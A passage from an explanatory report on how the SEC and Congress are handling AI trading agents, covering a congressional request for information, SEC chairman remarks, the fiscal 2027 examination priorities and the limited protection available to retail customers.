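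The letter also covers the other harms. Foster and Sherman asked whether the SEC had studied herding among agents trained on similar data, and the risk that agents act on manipulated information or rumours. They encouraged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in the software that brokers use to influence investors. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) notes that the letter is a request for information and accuses nobody of wrongdoing. Congress often makes such requests before deciding whether new rules are needed.

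The SEC appears to have published no reply by mid-August, two weeks after the deadline. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), a speech published in May before the letter arrived, Atkins praised the SEC's flexible treatment of electronic trading systems in the late 1990s, which let them operate under the rules for brokers instead of the stricter ones for exchanges. That suggests he would be reluctant to prescribe limits for agents, but he was describing his general approach, not answering the 13 questions.

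The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal year 2027, released on October 23, 2026, include how firms monitor the AI they use in trading, according to the National Law Review's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine*. For firms that offer automated advice, examiners will check whether the advice fits investors' profiles. This is close to a suitability check, but it applies to firms that the SEC examines, so it may not cover a general-purpose model that a customer connects to a brokerage account.

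More detailed guidance may not come soon. In October, the director of the SEC division that oversees investment advisers told them not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*). Advisers have lawyers and compliance staff, but a private customer usually has only the broker's terms to go by, which make the customer bear the loss.
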